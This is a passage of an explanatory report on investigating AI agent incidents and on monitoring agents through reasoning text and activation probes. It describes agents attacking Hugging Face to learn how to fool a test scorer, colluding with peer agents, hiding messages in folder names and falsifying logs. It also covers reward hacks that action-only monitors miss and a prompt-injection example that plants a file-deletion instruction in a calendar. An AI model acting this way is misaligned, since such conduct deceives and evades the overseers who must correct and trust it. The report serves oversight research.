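This problem limited the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research could not query the unreleased research model that ran most of the agents. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the remaining agents, but it might not behave like the research model in a rerun. Their account of the agents' motives therefore rests mainly on reasoning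 text.

That text did change the explanation of the attack. Before the investigation, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* described the goal as stealing test solutions. METR concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it, though the break-in is consistent with either motive.

The agents' earlier actions support METR's conclusion. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had found a way to calculate the correct answer to any of their tasks, so they had little need to steal answers. According to their reasoning text, they kept going because they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained this way. A rerun could have tested this by truthfully telling the agents that the scorer checked only the answer. If they had then submitted their answers and stopped, the evidence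 for METR's explanation would have been much stronger.

It is harder to say why so many agents joined in. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly took part in the attack. METR reports that they realised it was unethical and outside their task, but believed it would help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their "peers". They may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but the agreed scope excluded investigating this.

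Some of the agents' behaviour looks like loyalty to the group. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, and passed the results to the others. However, the agents that recruited them looked for volunteers with little of their budget left. One recruiter pointed out that its target had already seen its answer, which the agents understood to mean it had no score to lose. Volunteering is weak evidence of loyalty when the volunteer has nothing to lose. Reruns could have put the same request to agents with a good chance of success, or had it come from a stranger with an unrelated task.

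Occasionally, events during an incident provide something like a rerun. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's systems might also host the programs that the agents were supposed to attack. It sent other agents to look for a connection, and when they found none, it seemed to lose interest. We would expect this if the hope had motivated it. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

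### METR's proposals

In July 2026, shortly before it began work at OpenAI, METR had set out what a fuller investigation would need. Its proposals concern propensities, which *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs* defines as what models will try to do. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would mainly try to establish which motives drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

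Investigators would need reruns to answer some of METR's questions, such as whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Other questions concern the model's training, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

METR says that to answer these questions, independent researchers should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or working copies of the environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the resulting model's behaviour changes. This extends the counterfactual rerun to training, and could reveal where a motive came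 from. METR acknowledges that a full investigation might take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

The six-day Hugging Face investigation was one of these narrower investigations. Six of its seven questions resembled those in METR's proposals, but it did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate its four cybersecurity incidents, with wide-ranging access that includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

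## What do reasoning text and internal activations add to a record of actions?

A developer investigating its own agents usually has more than a log of their actions. It can read the original reasoning text, which in the OpenAI incident exposed falsified log entries. It can also record the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Either source might reveal something the actions do not, such as a plan the agent has not yet carried out. Researchers measure how much each source adds by giving a monitor different parts of the same run and comparing what it detects.

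### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is how well a monitor (a person or another model) can use a model's reasoning text to detect facts about its behaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) treats it as a more practical target than faithfulness, which nobody can measure directly. METR's experiment with maths clues showed that unfaithful text can still be useful to a monitor.

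In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI released a set of monitorability tests that other researchers have since reused. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describe three kinds:

- **Intervention tests** work like the hint test. Researchers change the input, and the monitor must tell from the reasoning that the change influenced the model's behaviour.
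- **Process tests** use problems that have only a few possible routes to a solution. The monitor looks for the necessary steps in the reasoning.
- **Outcome-property tests** ask the monitor to predict something about the final response, such as whether a finished program special-cases a test.

In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, the monitor sees the reasoning and some context but not the final answer. For outcome-property tests, its score is the geometric mean of the share it flags among runs with the property and the share it clears among runs without the property. A monitor that flags 90% of the runs with the property and clears 40% of those without it scores √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. A monitor that flags every run scores zero because it clears none of the runs without the property.

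Intervention tests often use a different score, based on the formula that Bürger and colleagues applied to hints. In the earlier example, at least 75% of the hinted answers depended on the hint. If a monitor flags the hint's influence in 30% of all hinted answers, its score is 30/75, or 40%. Scores are capped at 100%. This score doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every run would score 100%.

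Emmons and colleagues use a measure that takes fewer resources: a language model grades whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether they could reach the same answer from it. On hard problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved, its reasoning scored over 99% on both. This shows that the text contained the steps needed to reach the answer, but it could still have omitted something that influenced the answer, as in the diagnosis experiment by Bürger and colleagues.

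### When the "action" is only an answer

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, October 2026) seems to show that actions reveal very little. The study tested looped models, which pass each piece of text through the same layers several times so that they can compute more without writing more. A monitor saw the "action" alone, the reasoning alone, or both.

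In three of the eight tasks, the prompt included a fact the model was supposed to take into account, such as a user's preference. In the other five, it included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. These are the average scores for the larger of the two main models, Ouro-2.6B, at its default setting and with no instruction to hide anything.

| What the prompt added | Action only | Reasoning only | Both |
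| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A relevant fact (three tasks) | 86% | 99% | 100% |
| The user's guess (five tasks) | 6% | 56% | 60% |
| All eight tasks | 36% | 72% | 75% |

The paper defines the action-only condition inconsistently, but in its analysis the action is the text of the final answer. An answer that is little more than the letter C doesn't show whether the model worked it out or copied the user's guess. The monitor did much better on the tasks with a relevant fact because those prompts asked for a short explanation along with the answer, so the text it read also contained stated reasoning.

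For the smaller model, Ouro-1.4B, doubling the number of passes from four to eight lowered the action-only score on the preference task from 46% to 3%, while the reasoning-only score stayed at 100%. In one example, the final answer shrank from 156 tokens to six, leaving the chosen letter but no explanation.

We can conclude little about records of tool calls from these results, because Wang and colleagues left out the benchmark's agent and coding tasks, which were too difficult for the available looped models. The study does show that an answer alone is poor evidence of what influenced it.

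Giving the monitor more text did not always help. In a comparison of seven other models, most had a lower average score when the monitor read both the reasoning and the answer than when it read only the reasoning. Perhaps a tidy justification in the answer sometimes led the monitor to conclude that the model had worked independently.

### When commands reveal a fault

A log of commands contains much more evidence than a one-letter answer. *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) studied 1,095 reward hacks, which are runs where an agent passes an automatic check without doing the intended work. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and did coding tasks by typing commands. A monitor gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and a hack counted as caught if it scored at least as high as the most suspicious 5% or so of honest runs.

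About 77% of the hacks were visible in the actions alone. For example, an agent might write the expected answer straight into the output file, and anyone who saw that command would recognise the shortcut.

Detecting the other 23% of hacks depended on the agent's reasoning. A monitor that read the whole transcript caught them, but one that read only the commands and outputs missed them. In one example, the agent deletes code that the task required and then runs a copy command that would look the same in an honest solution.

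Omissions were more likely to escape notice. Detection depended on reasoning for 34% of the hacks where the agent left out some or all of the work, compared with 9% of those where it tampered with something, such as a program or a measurement. This makes sense because tampering usually requires an unusual command, whereas skipped work produces no entry. Noticing an omission requires knowing what the agent should have done.

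Ordinary-looking steps can also hide a fault when their significance depends on the sequence. OpenAI found that, in the run-up to the attack on Hugging Face, agents had put messages in the names of folders they created in the package store. Creating a folder is routine, so a reviewer who looked at one such command could easily miss that it was part of a conversation. The agent's reasoning might show who the message was for.

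### What a pooled score hides

Shiromani and Richter used a dataset whose creators had already compared the AUC of monitors with and without the agent's reasoning. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen hack higher than a randomly chosen honest run, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Removing the reasoning lowered the AUC only from 0.97 to 0.92, which suggests that reasoning adds little.

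Replacing an agent's reasoning with innocent-sounding text, while leaving every command and output unchanged, lowered a monitor's detection rate from 98% to 73% in a random sample of all the hacks it had initially caught. Shiromani and Richter call this kind of figure a false average, because it pools many hacks that are obvious from the commands with a smaller number that are not. For hacks whose detection depended on the reasoning, the same substitution lowered the rate from 96% to 4%.

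Even when the monitor was told to ignore the agent's account, its average suspicion was 0.84 with the original reasoning and 0.14 with the substitute, although the actions were identical. A team that wants the monitor to judge only the actions should therefore remove the reasoning from the transcript first, as Anthropic did when it tested its monitor on the Mythos 5 incident.

Evidence from outside the transcript helped the monitor more than any of the instructions did. When the monitor also received a correct solution to the task, it caught 48% of the hacks with substituted reasoning. Shiromani and Richter suggest that reliable detection would require an independent check of the work, which amounts to testing the end state.

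The 23% figure varied from 9.7% to 43.7%, depending on which model read the actions and how many false alarms the researchers allowed. The figure also excludes hacks that an agent named outright in a command, which any monitor would catch. In a separate experiment, three newer agents told to cheat produced 127 hacks, and a monitor reading only their actions caught 126. That experiment covered only 27 tasks, and language models labelled the hacks.

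### OpenAI's claim of an earlier alarm

Reasoning text may also give an earlier warning, since an agent can write about a plan before acting on it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems."

This is weaker evidence for the value of reasoning text than it first appears. OpenAI calls the system chain-of-thought monitoring, but the system examines tool actions and sequences of activity as well as reasoning. OpenAI does not say which of these would have triggered the alert, or describe a test in which the system read only one of them. The claim is also about what would have happened, and OpenAI made it about its own product.

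Actions alone would have revealed much of the danger. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that another of its systems, which reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tested. But an earlier alert helps only if staff act on it, and they had let the run continue after the network alert of June 27. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive an urgent alert should pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes.

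After the incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning text from one of the research model's training runs for unauthorised communication between agents. The overall rate of such communication had stayed fairly constant during training, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply.

Reasoning text may be becoming a weaker source of evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour, according to a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The card also reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability" for most output lengths, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less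 often than Sol overall, but concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

### How a probe reads activations

One alternative is a probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's activations. Researchers usually build one in four steps:

1. Collect many moments at which an agent is about to act, and label each one, for instance "a tool is needed" or "no tool is needed".
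2. Run the model on the text up to that moment and record its activations.
3. Find the weights that best separate the two labels.
4. Test the probe on examples that played no part in step 3.

For a probe that uses logistic regression, the estimated probability of the label is

*p* = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*),

where *z* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose there are only two activations, 1.2 and 0.5, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.9. The sum is 2.4 − 0.5 − 0.9 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the probe gives a 73% chance that a tool is needed. Real probes use hundreds or thousands of numbers.

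In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) used probes to predict tool use in two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. They took activations from just before each step, so the probes' input did not include the action itself. They converted the activations into a longer list of values, mostly zeros, called features, which are easier for a person to inspect. Probes on the raw activations were more accurate, but Tatsat and Shater preferred features because an auditor can see which ones contributed to a warning.

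The probe correctly judged whether a tool was needed in 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma, where guessing would be right about half the time. Its most interesting use is detecting when an agent fails to make a necessary tool call. On a set of recorded tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of those failures. A log of tool calls has no entry for a call the agent never made, so these flags could show an investigator where to look. But on the main test, the probe raised a false alarm in 23% of the steps where GPT-OSS needed no tool.

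The probe may only detect the kinds of request that usually call for a tool, since its labels came from the dataset's reference actions and not from what GPT-OSS did. The model may not use that information in choosing an action, so these results don't show that it represented the need for a tool and failed to act on it. Tatsat and Shater tested which features mattered to the probe by setting some of them to zero. Zeroing the top ten changed the probe's output in four of ten cases, but they stress that this is evidence about the probe and doesn't show that those features control the agent's actions.

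A second probe predicted whether the next tool call carried low, medium or high risk. It was right 90.3% of the time for GPT-OSS, but always answering "low" would have been right 88.8% of the time. The probe did identify 49 of the 69 high-risk calls. Its labels came from a list of keywords, and it transferred less well to another benchmark than the probe for tool need did.

### Probes that detect the situation and miss the action

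A probe can seem accurate at detecting dangerous decisions when it has only learned to recognise dangerous situations. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) demonstrated this with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. In one case, a user asked when their next yoga class was, and the calendar contained a planted instruction to delete a file.

Sinha separates exposure, which means that the agent has encountered the planted instruction, from commitment, which means that it goes on to make the unsafe tool call. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The probe learned to separate unsafe runs from all the others, a mixture of attacks that the agent resisted and runs with no attack. It then produced these warnings before the agent acted:

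| Type of run | Runs | Runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 40 | 18 |
| Attack, but the agent did not make the unsafe call | 99 | 99 |
| Attack, and the agent made the unsafe call | 141 | 141 |

The probe flagged every unsafe action in advance, but it also flagged every attack that the agent resisted. Unsafe runs made up 55% of flagged runs and half of all runs, so a flag was of little use in predicting what the agent would do.

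Sinha then trained new probes only on runs with an attack. Every example now contained a planted instruction, so its presence could not help separate the two groups. The best new probe predicted the unsafe call before it happened with an AUC of 0.853, compared with 0.672 for the original probe on the same attacked runs, so the original choice of comparison group had hidden a real signal.

But a simple classifier also found this signal in the words and word pairs of the agent's prompt, with an AUC of 0.855. When the test tasks were different from the training tasks, the probe did slightly better than the classifier (0.795 versus 0.780). Anyone who claims that a probe reveals something hidden should therefore compare it with a classifier trained on the visible text.

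Qwen predicted its own behaviour poorly when asked. It could tell almost perfectly whether it had received a planted instruction, but its forecast of whether it would obey had an AUC of only 0.615. Another method translates activations into sentences. Its descriptions included specific details unrelated to the task, such as a check of a savings balance during the yoga request, so they may be false, just as the model's stated reasoning may be.

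The results help explain a conflict in earlier research. Sinha describes a study by Fomin and colleagues in which a probe separated constructed examples perfectly but gave no warning in hundreds of cases where the model then acted unsafely. Fomin's team concluded that such probes detect the situation rather than the action. Sinha reproduced that pattern and traced it to the choice of training examples, but did not rerun Fomin's data. The effect also varies between models. A probe trained on the same flawed comparison tracked both exposure and commitment in OLMo-2-7B, while the one in Mistral-7B predicted commitment but tended to rank exposed runs below clean ones.

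Sinha tested only small models, in runs of three steps each. Most outside investigators could not repeat the method on a leading proprietary model, because the developer does not give them its activations. Once the unsafe call appears in the log, a simple rule that checks the tool's name identifies it perfectly, so a probe is most useful before the agent acts or where the relevant text is missing.

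### Checking a probe against behaviour

A probe turns activations into a number, but labels are needed to know what the number means. In Sinha's experiment, the labels came from the agent's tool calls. A run counted as unsafe if the first call named a tool that the attacker wanted the agent to use. Sinha recomputed all 280 labels from the saved runs, and they all matched. Without the record of tool calls, nobody would have discovered that the first probe detected every unsafe run but also raised 99 false alarms on attacks that the agent resisted.

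Shiromani and Richter give a similar warning about a probe they trained on a monitor's activations. With the substituted reasoning, the probe separated hacks from honest runs with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.57 for the monitor's stated verdict. This gap does not establish that the monitor detected the hacks and failed to report them. When the researchers inserted an obviously destructive command, the monitor flagged it every time, however innocent the reasoning sounded, so it could evidently respond to clear signs in the actions. But the test could not show whether, in ambiguous cases, the monitor detected signs of a hack without reporting them or did not detect any.

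A probe meant to detect a motive is even harder to check, because researchers can use a log to label an unsafe tool call but not a wish to sabotage the project. Smith and colleagues found the same shortage of reliable labels for deception. Researchers could train a probe on models with assigned motives, such as those that Højmark and colleagues trained to please a particular party, but the probe might detect a side effect of that training instead of the motive. To find out, they would have to change what the model believes about that party's wishes and see whether the probe's reading predicts the change in behaviour.
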